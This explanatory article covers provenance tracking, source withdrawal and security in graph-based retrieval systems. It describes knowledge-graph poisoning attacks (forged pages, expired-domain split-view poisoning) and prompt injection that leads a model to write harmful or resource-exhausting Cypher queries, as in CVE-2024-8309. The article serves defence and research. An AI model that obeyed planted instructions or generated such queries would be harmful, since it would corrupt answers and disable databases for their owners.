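GraphRAGProv keeps the exact source text for each triple and uses it to trace answers. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) demonstrates this with a question about the nationality of the director of the film *Kafr Kasem*. One of the source passages describes Borhane Alaouié as "a Lebanese film director".

A language model turns this into the triple (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese) and supplies a quotation for each part. The word "nationality" doesn't appear in the passage, so the model has to support that relation by quoting the words that imply it, "is a" and "Lebanese".

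A separate program, the localizer, then searches the passage for each quotation and records its position. It uses no language model and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. If it can't find a quotation, the system prompts the model to correct it. A quotation that the localizer still can't find doesn't count as exact evidence. This catches invented or inaccurate quotations, but the localizer can't check whether the words support the triple.

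GraphRAGProv gives each extraction its own identifier, even if another passage has already produced the same triple. It uses RDF-star to connect this identifier to the triple, the passage and the quotations, and named graphs to keep the triples from different paragraphs apart.

To answer a question, the language model writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. A simplified version for *Kafr Kasem* would be:

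```
SELECT ?nationality WHERE {
  :Kafr_Kasem  :director     ?person .
  ?person      :nationality  ?nationality .
}
```

The names with question marks are variables. The database looks for a person who fits both lines and returns "Lebanese" as the final answer. No language model rewrites it, and the system doesn't search the text if the query finds nothing.

### The provenance polynomial

A program called NPCS rewrites the query so that the database also calculates a provenance polynomial, an expression that records which statements produced the answer and how the query combined them. Database researchers Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced the underlying theory in 2007. Let $id_1$ be the statement that Alaouié directed the film and $id_2$ the statement that he is Lebanese. The polynomial for "Lebanese" is

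$$P = id_1 \otimes id_2.$$

Multiplication means that the answer needs both statements. Addition means that there is more than one way to reach the answer. If another passage also described Alaouié as Lebanese, its statement would have the identifier $id_3$, and the polynomial would become

$$P = (id_1 \otimes id_2) \oplus (id_1 \otimes id_3) = id_1 \otimes (id_2 \oplus id_3).$$

Replacing each identifier with 1 and doing ordinary arithmetic gives the number of derivations, here $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. Setting an identifier to 0 removes its statement. Removing $id_2$ leaves one derivation, but removing $id_1$ leaves none, because nothing else connects Alaouié to the film. The same calculation can show which answers depend on a source the owner no longer trusts.

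Different answers have different polynomials. Suppose $s_1$ is the statement that Corvane supplies Halden, $s_2$ the true statement that Orrin owns Corvane, and $s_3$ the forged one that Brask does. A query for the owner of Halden's supplier would return both companies:

$$P_{\text{Orrin}} = s_1 \otimes s_2, \qquad P_{\text{Brask}} = s_1 \otimes s_3.$$

A user would see the conflict and could look up the page behind each name, but counting derivations would be a poor way to choose between the names. An attacker who planted five passages about Brask would give that name five derivations against Orrin's one, and the polynomial can't show that one person wrote all five.

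### Complete traces for 311 of 400 questions

El Amrani and Galárraga tested the system on 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, and 200 from MuSiQue. They counted a trace as complete if every identifier in the polynomial led to its statement and to matching words in the source.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
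| Query ran | 200 | 198 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| System recovered the polynomial | 193 | 118 |
| Trace was complete | 193 | 118 |

Whenever the system recovered a polynomial, it traced the answer back to the source text. The main weakness was that 64 of the MuSiQue queries ran but returned no results. Another 16 returned an answer without a usable polynomial.

The test was also much easier than normal use. The system built each graph only from the passages that the question set marks as relevant, so it didn't have to find them. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had access to the question, the expected answer and the reasoning behind it while building the graph and writing the query. El Amrani and Galárraga acknowledge that the results don't show how well the system would handle unseen questions. Even so, the model failed to get any answer to a third of the MuSiQue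 questions, which suggests that coverage would be a serious problem in practice.

Other systems, such as KAG, which also builds graphs from documents, search the text when the graph gives no result. KAG reportedly answered from its graph alone in 34 per cent of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18 per cent on MuSiQue. These figures aren't comparable with GraphRAGProv's, because KAG didn't have the same help, but they show why a developer might want a fallback even though it makes answers harder to trace.

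### Complete traces with mistakes in them

Some of the 311 complete traces contain errors. One question was which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. GraphRAGProv gave the correct answer, India, and the trace led to the word "Indian" in the source. But the word described the film, and the model had applied it to the director. The localizer had correctly located the quotation, so only a person who read the passage would notice the mistake.

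Another question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* stopped operating. The answer, 1986, was right, and the source text supported both statements the query used. However, the query never checked that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game. It might have reached the right year because the model already had the expected answer. The polynomial was a correct record of a calculation that didn't answer the question.

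El Amrani and Galárraga don't say how often such mistakes occurred. Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give some idea in *GraphMERT*, where they built graphs from medical papers on diabetes and scored how factual the triples were. Triples from a general-purpose language model scored 40.2 per cent. Those from their own specialised model, which all lead back to a source sentence, scored 69.8 per cent, so even a graph with good provenance can contain many false statements.

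A trace can also correct a wrong assumption about which passages an answer needs. For a question about the Caledon River, the question set lists two supporting passages, but the trace showed that one of them was enough to answer it.

When a query returns no results, there is no polynomial to inspect. One question was when the father of a man named Aldobrandino was born. The graph contained the father and his date of birth, but it had two identifiers for him, one with the family link and the other with the date, so the query couldn't connect them. El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause by examining the graph and the query directly.

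GraphRAGProv would help just as little in finding a split caused by UKPA, because the user would see only an empty result. LogicPoison would leave a trace, but every check would succeed. The answer would lead to the statement that Brask owns Corvane, and the statement to those exact words on a trusted page. The owner would need an earlier version of the page to see that someone had swapped the names. El Amrani and Galárraga didn't test the system against attacks, so it's still unclear how useful its traces would be to an investigator.

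### When a language model writes the answer

Most GraphRAG systems have a language model write the answer instead of computing it with a query. Neo4j's online LLM Knowledge Graph Builder finds the chunks closest to the question, adds entities up to two steps away, and gives them all to the model. Users can then see a list of these chunks and entities, which Chellani presents in *Introduction to the Neo4j LLM knowledge graph builder* as a way to make answers transparent. The list shows what the model received, but not which parts the model used. If only one of ten chunks mentions Brask, the user has to read through them to find it.

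Asking the model for its sources is unreliable. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) had three models pick out the sentences behind an answer. Those sentences alone led to the same answer in 74 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 65 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 53 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question also worked poorly, even when the selection covered a tenth of the document.

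Their own method, BLIP, works out a sufficient source after the model has answered. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, only the ability to ask it more questions. Let $T$ be the full text, $Q$ the question and $L(T, Q)$ the model's answer. BLIP looks for a selection of sentences $P$ from the text such that

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q),$$

where $\equiv$ means that the answers are the same or equivalent. The selection must also be minimal, so that removing any one sentence changes the answer.

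Trying every possible selection would take far too long, since a text of $n$ sentences has $2^n$ of them. BLIP works in two stages:

1. **Pruning.** The software divides the text into blocks, usually 20, and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It then looks for a small group of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer, either by adding one block at a time or by repeatedly narrowing down the list.
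2. **Refinement.** The software removes sentences from that group and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, the sentences stay out. If it changes, they go back in.

Removing sentences one by one from the full text took more than two hours per document in one set of scientific papers and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues report that BLIP costs about as much as asking the question once.

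One use is checking answers drawn from police records. Journalists working with the researchers want to extract the names of officers who used force from more than 3,500 cases, some with documents dozens of pages long. Checking a few source sentences that lead the model to the same answer is much quicker than checking the whole file.

Sentences that are enough for a model to produce an answer may not be enough to justify it to a person. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone has the same average, so BLIP could return only the 3 as the source. If the model's answer is wrong, BLIP finds text that reproduces the wrong answer.

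This makes BLIP less useful against poisoning. Suppose the model receives the genuine sentence about Orrin and a forged one about Brask, and answers "Brask". BLIP would probably keep the forged sentence and remove the genuine one, because the model can give the same answer without it. The user would then see support for the false claim but not the evidence against it. BLIP can look for several sufficient sources, but they all have to lead to the same answer. GraphRAGProv's query, by contrast, would return both owners.

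BLIP also can't trace an answer past the text the model received. In Microsoft GraphRAG, it might identify the sentence in a community summary that names Brask as the owner, but finding the web page that sentence came from would still require a record made during ingestion.

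## Rating, authenticating and withdrawing sources

A correct trace can lead to a forged document. If an attacker publishes a page stating that Brask Capital owns Corvane Cells, every step from the answer back to that page can be correct even though the page is false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between information that influences an AI agent's decision and information that justifies it.

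The ingestion record shows which statements came from which source. The graph's owner can use it to give more weight to reliable sources, check that a document came from its stated publisher, and remove what a bad document added.

### Trust ratings

Liang and colleagues tested a simple trust rating as a defence against GRAGPoison, an attack that plants false relations shared by many questions. They added a sentence to every paragraph rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. On MuSiQue, the attack success rate fell from 89.2 to 45.7 per cent. Paraphrasing the questions had lowered it by only 1.5 points.

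This is a best case, because the team knew which passages it had forged. A real owner has to rate a website before knowing whether anything on it is false. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of the forged passages had received 5 out of 5 and had worked as well as unlabelled ones, the ASR would have been about 57 per cent ($0.75 \times 45.7 + 0.25 \times 89.2$). A low rating for an honest website could also lead the model to ignore a true statement.

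Even with perfect labels, nearly half the attacks succeeded, though some of those successes may have been mistakes the system would have made anyway. The label was also only a sentence in the text, which the extracting model could drop. Liang and colleagues suggest storing the rating with each entity, relation and summary, using it to rank the retrieved material, and telling the model to prefer highly rated sources. Keeping the rating in a separate field would also be safer, because an attacker can write "5 out of 5" on a forged page.

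Source ratings give no protection against edits to a highly rated source. If an attacker changes the name of Corvane's owner in a trusted article, as in TKPA or LogicPoison, the false statement gets 5 out of 5. A small trade website that still names Orrin Holdings might get 3, so the rating would help the attacker.

Owners can also check whether sources agree. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests this for data from web crawls. For example, an owner could trust a picture's caption only if the same picture and caption appear together on many websites, which forces an attacker to poison many of them. For a knowledge graph, this would exclude true facts that appear on only one page, and websites that copy from each other can make a single forgery look like agreement.

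A third option is to have people assess documents before they enter the collection. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes a system in which a committee of experts certifies each document, and users can later recalculate the ranking to confirm that the software selected the right documents. This suits a few thousand official records better than a crawl of the web, and the experts can still miss a careful forgery.

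### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A content hash is the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier, a short code that software calculates from a document. Changing one character gives a different code, and with a modern hash function nobody can realistically construct a second document with the same code. A matching hash proves that the document hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

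A digital signature can show who published a document. The publisher signs the document's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed that exact text. The reader still needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher. A correctly signed document may also contain the publisher's own errors.

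An append-only log records changes in order and doesn't allow anyone to remove or rewrite an entry. One way to enforce this is to include the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. If someone alters entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the owner should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else or have another party sign it.

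*MemMark* (2026) applies a related idea to the memories of AI agents. It hashes each memory decision, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree until one remains, and signs that hash. Someone can then check a single decision against the signed hash without the rest of the log. If the tree combines hashes in pairs, checking one of a million decisions requires about 20 other hashes.

The table shows how these tools would respond to a forged page, a website that has changed hands, and tampering with the graph.

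| Check | Forged page | Expired domain with a new owner | Edge changed after ingestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the document | Passes, since the forged text matches its own hash | Fails if the graph's owner kept a hash of the old page | Passes, since the document is the same |
| Publisher's signature | Fails if the page imitates a publisher that signs its work | Fails unless the new owner also has the old key | Passes, since it covers only the document |
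| Append-only log of the graph | Shows when the page arrived and what it added | Shows what each version added | Shows the change, or an edge with no matching entry |

A forger can sign a page under an invented name, and the signature will be valid. The graph's owner therefore needs a list of accepted publishers as well as a way to check signatures. The agencies similarly warn that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, help establish where content came from but can't show whether it is true.

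An expired domain is harder to notice because the web address stays the same. Suppose the second website in the running example closes, and an attacker buys its address and puts up a copy of the old page with Brask in place of Orrin. The graph's owner may still give that address a high rating, and the next crawl will replace the true statement with the false one. The agencies call this split-view poisoning because the page a collector approved differs from the one later users download. They estimate that buying enough expired domains to poison a large dataset often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. Those estimates are for datasets made up of links to images. An attacker who wants to change one fact in a graph might need only one domain, if a suitable one has expired.

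For a fixed dataset, the agencies recommend publishing a hash with every link and discarding any download that doesn't match. That rule doesn't work for a graph that must stay current, because a legitimate correction also changes the hash. According to the guidance, ordinary web crawls have no original approved version to compare with. A mismatch can still prompt a review, and the graph's owner could treat a website as a new, unrated source when its domain gets a new owner.

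Detecting an altered edge requires a check on the graph itself. The ingestion software could sign every statement it writes, so that any edge added without the signing key would lack a valid signature. This would have exposed the sanitiser that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added to the production code graph, if their login had no access to the key. Signing wouldn't help against an attacker who controls the ingestion software, because the software would sign the false statements too. Because the code graph used a shared session, a database log would have shown the change but not who made it.

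The agencies recommend combining the three tools so that publishers sign the original data, whoever revises it signs the revision, and a signed append-only record tracks every change. Their advice is mainly about training data, but the same steps suit a graph. Few AI agents seem to have such protection. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. Their selection wasn't exhaustive, so other examples may exist.

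### Which answers survive a withdrawal

Once the owner decides that a document is bad, the provenance polynomial shows which answers depend on it. Suppose Halden Motors has two battery suppliers, and a user asks which investment firm owns one of them. The graph contains four statements, each from a different document:

- $a$: Corvane Cells supplies Halden Motors.
- $b$: Orrin Holdings owns Corvane Cells.
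- $c$: Arvel Power supplies Halden Motors.
- $d$: Orrin Holdings owns Arvel Power.

The answer is Orrin Holdings, and there are two ways to reach it:

$$P = (a \otimes b) \oplus (c \otimes d).$$

The owner then learns that the document behind $b$ is a forgery. Setting $b$ to 0 gives

$$P = (a \otimes 0) \oplus (c \otimes d) = c \otimes d.$$

The derivation through Corvane is lost, but the one through Arvel remains, so the answer is still Orrin. An answer derived only from $a$ and $b$ would disappear, because the graph would no longer contain evidence for it. It could still be true, since the forger might have copied a true fact.

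The calculation depends on an accurate list of the documents that support each statement. If the forged page were also the only source for $d$, both derivations would fail. If a genuine company register also stated $b$, $b$ would stay, and the owner would remove only the forged page from $b$'s list of sources.

### Text that blends several sources

Deletion is harder when a language model has combined several documents into one piece of text. Suppose three pages mention Corvane, one of them forged, and the software merges their descriptions:

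> Corvane Cells, a battery maker controlled by Brask Capital, supplies Halden Motors and is expanding its factory.

Removing the forged page from the list of sources leaves this sentence unchanged. The software can't subtract the page's contribution, because the model chose the wording after reading all three descriptions. The model has to write a new description from the two that remain. It also has to rewrite the summary of Corvane's community and any larger community's summary that drew on it.

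The communities themselves may also change. NodeRAG's *Incremetal update* (2025), from the developers of a competing system, says that even a few new nodes can disrupt the Leiden algorithm's groups, forcing the software to recalculate communities and summaries at every level. Removing nodes or edges can presumably do the same. If the forged page provided the only link between two groups of companies, they may no longer belong in the same community.

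*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured how much bad material remains if the owner ignores these effects. Choudhary used Claude Sonnet to build a graph from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which had actually been retracted. The graph contained extracted claims, merged entities, community summaries and 21,373 edges that software inferred from the claims by fixed rules. A search counted as contaminated if its top results included anything the model would no longer produce without the withdrawn evidence.

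Before any cleanup, 32.2 per cent of searches were contaminated. Deleting the claims extracted from the retracted papers reduced this only to 28.0 per cent. In a second test, which withdrew every claim that used an unsound type of relation, deletion left the share unchanged at 36.8 per cent. Most of the harm came from the inferred edges and the summaries.

Rebuilding the whole graph removes the old text but also changes much that is unrelated to the retractions. Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts and found 29,475 differences. Leaving out the retracted papers accounted for only 6,248. The two builds had no summary in common, and if each had about 2,784 claims, the number in the main graph, they shared only around 1,100. An owner who compares the graph before and after a rebuild therefore can't tell which changes came from the withdrawal. A system that saves and reuses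 the model's earlier output should vary less.

### Receipts from the model

Choudhary's alternative, PolyGraph, requires the model to give a receipt for everything it adds to the graph. The receipt lists one or more sets of source statements, each of which the model considers sufficient on its own. If $S_1$ to $S_m$ are those sets and $D$ is the withdrawn evidence, the item stays when

$$S_i \cap D = \varnothing \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

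For the question about Halden's suppliers, the sets would be $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c, d\}$. Withdrawing $b$ affects only the first set, so the answer still holds, as it did with the polynomial. Checking the whole graph took at most 21 milliseconds and needed no language model.

A database can calculate a polynomial exactly, but a receipt is only the model's own account of what it relied on. To test the receipts, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. He counted the item as still supported if the model said yes at least four times, and as unsupported if it said yes at most once.

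The receipts for merged entities were right in 35 of the 45 cases with a clear result. For summaries they were right in only 10 of 28, and in every error the software kept a summary it should have deleted. The model had listed evidence for individual sentences, but the software treated each set as support for the whole summary, so evidence for one sentence could keep unsupported sentences in place. With a separate receipt for each sentence, accuracy rose to 100 per cent for the retractions and 88 per cent for the unsound relation. The software could then delete only the unsupported sentences, which preserved 33 of 35 affected summaries.

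Ignoring the original receipts for summaries, but trusting those for the rest of the graph, reduced contaminated searches to 0.4 per cent after the retractions and 0.8 per cent after the other withdrawal. Searches still found at least 99.8 per cent of what they should have.

The test measures what the model would still write. This isn't quite what the victim of a forgery needs to know, because a model may repeat a claim from its training even when no remaining document supports it. Choudhary acknowledges this and notes that a legal duty to erase information would require checking the sources themselves.

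### How current tools delete a document

Many tools offer no way to delete a document. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source GraphRAG systems and found that five could delete one. None of the five had documentation or tests covering whether the resulting graph matched one that had never contained the document.

Microsoft GraphRAG originally had to rebuild its index to take in new material. Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* describes a new update command for added content. Microsoft's *CLI Reference*, which seems to cover an older release, lists an "update" command but no "delete" command. Without a delete command, an owner has to remove the file and rebuild the index. The software reuses saved model output by default, which should make rebuilding cheaper and limit unrelated changes.

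LightRAG can delete a document and rebuild the affected entities and relations from extractions it saved during indexing, according to its developers' documentation (HKUDS, *LightRAG*). When Allu deleted a tenth of a collection of 11,402 passages, LightRAG took 3.7 hours and made 2,187 calls to a language model. That is about 12 seconds and two calls per deleted passage, so removing one forged page should usually be quick. A page about companies that appear throughout the collection could take longer.

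By default, LightRAG saves answers and returns the same one when a user repeats a question, so the owner should clear the saved answers after withdrawing a source. HKUDS provides a tool for this. LightRAG's default settings also limit the number of file names it stores for an entity or relation, so a search by file name could miss a forged page that mentions a well-known company.

According to FalkorDB's *Incremental Updates*, FalkorDB's tool removes an edge if all the chunks behind it came from the deleted document, and keeps it if another document also supports it. According to a newer version of that page, FalkorDB's *incremental updates*, the tool stores up to five separate descriptions of an entity and can remove one without using a language model. If there are more than five, a model summarises them. When a deletion affects a summary, the tool rebuilds it only if the current version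 of the software recorded all the remaining mentions. Otherwise it keeps the old summary, which could still name Brask as Corvane's owner.

AWS Labs' toolkit can archive the old version of a page when a new one arrives, but according to its *Versioned Updates*, searches ignore versions unless the owner turns versioning on. Otherwise, a forged version can keep influencing answers after the publisher has corrected the page. The owner also chooses which details identify a document. If these are only the title and author, the software could archive the genuine page when a forged one copies both. A web address is usually safer, although it doesn't help with an expired domain. During an investigation, the owner can use versions to query the graph as it stood on an earlier date.

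Allu designed Lightfoot so that deleting documents leaves exactly the graph that a new build from the remaining documents would produce, if the build uses the same saved extractions. Lightfoot keeps a separate description for each chunk and never uses a model to merge them. It treats two names as one entity if their embeddings are similar enough, and this decision depends only on those two names and their types. Deleting the same tenth of the collection took 14 seconds and no model calls. Allu found that the digital fingerprints of the resulting graph and a fresh build matched.

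The same comparison found a small fault in HippoRAG 2, which also deletes without a model. Its deletions were exact on the standard question sets, but on an artificial collection of very similar names, the graph was left with 565 fewer edges than a rebuilt one. HippoRAG 2 links each name to a limited number of its closest matches, and when a deletion removes one of those matches, the next closest doesn't take its place.

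A graph can still contain errors after exact deletion. On the same artificial collection, an earlier version of Lightfoot merged different customer accounts into one entity because their names differed only by a number. Allu added a rule that keeps such names separate.

A deleted page can also come back. FalkorDB's batch-update tool adds any file marked as "modified" that is not already in the graph. If the owner withdraws a forged page and the attacker later edits it, an automatic crawl could mark the page as modified and put it back in the graph. The owner therefore has to block the source as well as delete the document.

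## Queries that exhaust an openCypher database

An attacker with only read permission can overload a graph database with a single query, without changing what the graph contains or which records a system selects. The query can be very short because openCypher looks for every match to a pattern, so one line can produce three results or three billion, depending on the graph.

### Three short queries with very large results

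Suppose every company in a graph has ten outgoing "supplies" edges, and a user wants to see everything downstream of Corvane Cells, up to six steps away. In openCypher, this part of the pattern covers the whole range:

```
-[:SUPPLIES*1..6]->
```

The database finds 10 paths of one step, 100 of two steps, and so on up to a million of six steps:

$$10 + 10^2 + 10^3 + 10^4 + 10^5 + 10^6 = 1{,}111{,}110.$$

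Changing the 6 to a 7 raises the total to 11,111,110. Removing the arrowhead instead lets the path follow edges backwards as well. If each company has ten suppliers as well as ten customers, there are then 20 choices at the first step and 19 at each later step, which gives about 52 million paths of up to six steps. In a graph of a few thousand companies, nearly all of these paths end at a company the database has already found, but it still counts each path as a separate match.

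A query with no paths at all can be worse. Suppose it matches any company and any person, without specifying an edge between them, and the graph has 100,000 of each. The database returns every possible pair, called a Cartesian product, which is $100{,}000 \times 100{,}000$, or ten billion, rows. At a million rows a second, that would take nearly three hours. This is an easy mistake to make. If someone calls the same company `c` in one half of a query and `company` in the other, the two halves are no longer connected.

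The third case needs only a tiny graph. Imagine a production process with 30 stages and two firms at each stage, where both firms deliver to both firms at the next stage. The graph has 60 nodes and 116 edges. A path from the first stage to the last has two choices at every stage, so the number of paths is

$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824.$$

A program could check whether goods can get from one end to the other by marking each firm it reaches, and it would finish after looking at 116 edges. This method isn't enough for a query that needs the paths themselves.

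### A rule that guarantees an end

Two companies that own shares in each other form a loop, and a search for ownership paths of any length could follow it forever. Cypher prevents this by not letting a path use the same edge twice. A path therefore can't have more steps than the graph has edges, so a finite graph has a finite number of such paths and the search must end.

The rule against reusing an edge doesn't prevent a search from taking a thousand years. In the production process, every edge leads to the next stage, so no path can return to an earlier edge and the rule removes none of the billion paths. In a graph with loops, the rule removes some paths but can leave an enormous number. If every one of 20 nodes has an edge to every other, there are at least $18!$ routes between two given nodes, or about 6.4 million billion, because that many visit each of the other 18 exactly once.

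### Hard puzzles in a few lines

Cypher can also turn a path into a list of its nodes or edges and do calculations on the list. The main tool is a function called `reduce`, which goes through a list and updates a running value at each item. For a starting value $\iota$ and an update rule $f$,

$$\text{reduce}[\iota, f]\,([a_1, \dots, a_n]) = f(\dots f(f(\iota, a_1), a_2) \dots, a_n).$$

With a starting value of 0 and addition as the rule, openCypher's `reduce` function adds up the tolls along a delivery route. If a query filters on the total, for example to keep only the routes whose tolls come to exactly 40 euros, the database may not be able to tell whether a route qualifies until the route is complete, so it builds every route and discards most of them.

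Gheerbrant, Libkin and Rogova showed in *Dangers of List Processing in Querying Property Graphs* (2025) that short queries of this kind can express NP-hard problems. No known method solves every large case of such a problem reasonably fast. One example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a target. With the numbers −18, −35, 37, −1 and 54 and a target of 1, one answer is −35, 37 and −1.

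To turn this into a graph question, the researchers made a chain of nodes with two parallel edges at each step. One edge carries the next number and the other carries 0, so each path through the chain represents one selection of the numbers. A four-line query then matches all the shortest paths from start to end and keeps those with the right total. With 25 numbers, there are $2^{25}$ paths.

They ran the query on Neo4j, on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and stopped it after five minutes.

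| Nodes in the chain | Paths | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8,192 | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1.8 seconds |
| 23 | 4,194,304 | 19 seconds |
| 26 | 33,554,432 | 162 seconds |
| 27 | 67,108,864 | Every run timed out |

Each extra node roughly doubled the time. At the same speed per path, the production process with 60 firms would take nearly an hour and a half. A specialised program could solve a subset-sum puzzle with 26 small numbers almost instantly, but the database cannot detect that the query is such a puzzle.

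The other main test was the Hamiltonian path problem, finding a route that visits every node exactly once. The query needed only two functions simpler than `reduce`, one that checks a condition on every item in a list and one that returns the list's length. Gheerbrant and colleagues generated random graphs of different sizes and densities, where density is the probability of an edge between any two nodes. At a density of 0.3, the median time was 56 milliseconds with eight nodes and 103 seconds with nine, and the database could not handle ten. At densities above 0.7, it could not handle five nodes. The largest graph on which it found an answer had 19 nodes.

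The result for five nodes looks suspiciously bad. A five-node graph with at most one edge between each pair has fewer than 6,500 paths from a given start that don't repeat an edge, and searching them should not take five minutes. The test graphs therefore probably had edges in both directions between many pairs. The conclusion about very small graphs still holds, but the number of edges indicates the danger better than the number of nodes.

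The rule on edges could itself have caused the failures, since finding a path that obeys it can also be NP-hard. To test this, the researchers ran a query without list functions that looked for a path whose edges all had one label except for a single edge with another. On graphs of the same density, this query handled at least about three times as many nodes before the database ran out of memory, usually in a millisecond or less. The subset-sum query failed on small graphs, although shortest paths are normally easy to find. Both results suggest that the list functions caused the failures. Two ordinary SQL databases, Postgres and DuckDB, also could not solve the two puzzles on graphs of any realistic size, so switching products would not help much.

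One query in the paper needs no graph, so a limit on path length would not stop it. It nests one `reduce` inside another to produce every subset of a list of numbers, and a list of 30 numbers has over a billion subsets.

### People who write such queries by accident

Gheerbrant and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to 45 master's students who had passed a course on graph databases. Of these, 78 per cent could explain the Hamiltonian path query and 55 per cent wrote a fully correct subset-sum query. But only 7 per cent chose the right range, between 10 and 100 nodes, when asked how large a graph would have to be before the Hamiltonian query timed out. More than half thought it could handle at least 10,000 nodes.

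Textbooks, blogs and manuals teach this style of query, according to the paper. Language models learn from much the same material, so they may also write such queries and be no better than people at judging how much computation they require.

The researchers advise designers of future query languages to ban list functions from filters but allow them in the results, as long as they don't build lists of lists. A database owner could enforce a similar rule today with software that rejects such filters. This would block the puzzles, but some other queries would still require a lot of computation. For example, to add up the tolls on every possible route without filtering any out, the database still has to go through every route.

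### Who can send one

Anyone who can log in to the database can send a costly query. A new Neo4j installation accepts connections only from the same machine and requires a login, according to Neo4j's *Configuration settings*. The risk grows when the owner opens the database to a network, especially if many people share the password.

Other people can reach the database through a badly written application, using the graph version of SQL injection. A visitor who types Cypher into a website's search box could add an unconnected pattern to the query or lengthen a path in it, without altering any data. The usual remedy is to send the visitor's text as a parameter, separate from the query.

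Parameters don't solve the problem when a language model writes the whole query. In such a text-to-Cypher system, the model receives the question and the graph's schema (its labels, relation types and properties), and an attacker can ask in plain English for something that uses a lot of the database's resources. The attacker might not need to use the system, because instructions in a document in the model's input can also influence the query.

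An innocent question can do the same damage. A model could reasonably translate "How is Halden Motors connected to Brask Capital?" into a search for all paths of any length between the two companies. Neo4j warns in a post about its MCP server that a model has no built-in way to tell how much work a query requires, and can accidentally produce a huge Cartesian product or a traversal across millions of nodes that stalls the whole system. A log of the questions would show no sign of an attack, because the user was asking an ordinary question.

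### CVE-2024-8309 and a later flaw in Langroid

The best-known security flaw in a text-to-Cypher tool affected LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models. Its GraphCypherQAChain component used a model to turn a question into a Cypher query, then ran the query. In version 0.2.5, a user could word a question so that the model wrote a harmful query, which the component ran with all the permissions of its database login. NIST's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, from October 2024, lists data theft, unauthorised changes and denial of service among the possible effects.

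The denial of service in that record comes from deleting all the data, not from a resource-intensive search. A read-only login prevents the deletion but does not stop such a search.

Experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. NIST, the US standards institute, scored it 9.8 out of 10, while huntr.dev, the platform that reported it, gave it 4.9. Red Hat rates the impact as low in *CVE-2024-8309*, because an attacker needs a system that accepts questions from users and because LangChain had already told developers in its documentation to restrict access. But question-answering systems are built to accept questions from users, so an attacker will often have what they need.

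Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to SQL Injection in GraphCypherQAChain* recommended a setting that developers must deliberately switch on, checks on the input or a list of permitted actions, and clearer warnings. The current code has such a setting, `allow_dangerous_requests`, which is off by default. LangChain describes it as a way to make developers acknowledge the danger, and advises them to give the database login only the permissions it needs. Turning the setting on doesn't make queries safer, and LangChain's own example code turns it on. LangChain's *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* warns that narrow permissions reduce the risk of running model-written queries but don't remove it.

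A similar flaw turned up in July 2026 in Langroid, another toolkit for AI agents. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2576* (2026), Langroid's Neo4j agent passed model-written Cypher to the database unchecked. The maintainers had already fixed the same weakness in the SQL agent but not in the graph agent. Version 0.65.5 limits the retrieval tool to reading and blocks commands that reach files, networks or administrative functions unless the developer allows them.

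That is a stronger fix than LangChain's, because the software now inspects each query. But the advisory mentions no limit on query time or resource use, and a search for a billion paths is read-only and uses no forbidden command. Database owners need separate limits for such queries, starting with how long a query may run.

### Time limits

A time limit works against all three of the queries at the start of this section, whatever makes them expensive. Neo4j leaves it off by default. These are its main limits on transactions, the units of work in which queries run:

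| Neo4j limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Time for one transaction | None |
| Interval between checks for expired transactions | 2 seconds |
| Transactions running at once | 1,000 |
| Memory for one transaction | No separate limit |
| Memory for all transactions together | 70 per cent of the heap, the main working memory |

Neo4j's *Database transactions* recommends setting a time limit on transactions and uses ten seconds as an example. However, a client program can set its own limit, which overrides the database owner's even when the client's is longer. A limit of zero lets the transaction run indefinitely, according to Neo4j's documentation for one of its client libraries. Neo4j versions 4.2 to 5.2 ignored requests for more time than the owner allowed, but later versions accept them.

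The owner's limit is therefore a useful default but a poor defence against someone who has the database password and writes their own program. It works better for a text-to-Cypher system, where the application connects to the database and the model supplies only the query. Neo4j's MCP server, for example, stops read queries after 30 seconds unless its owner changes the setting.

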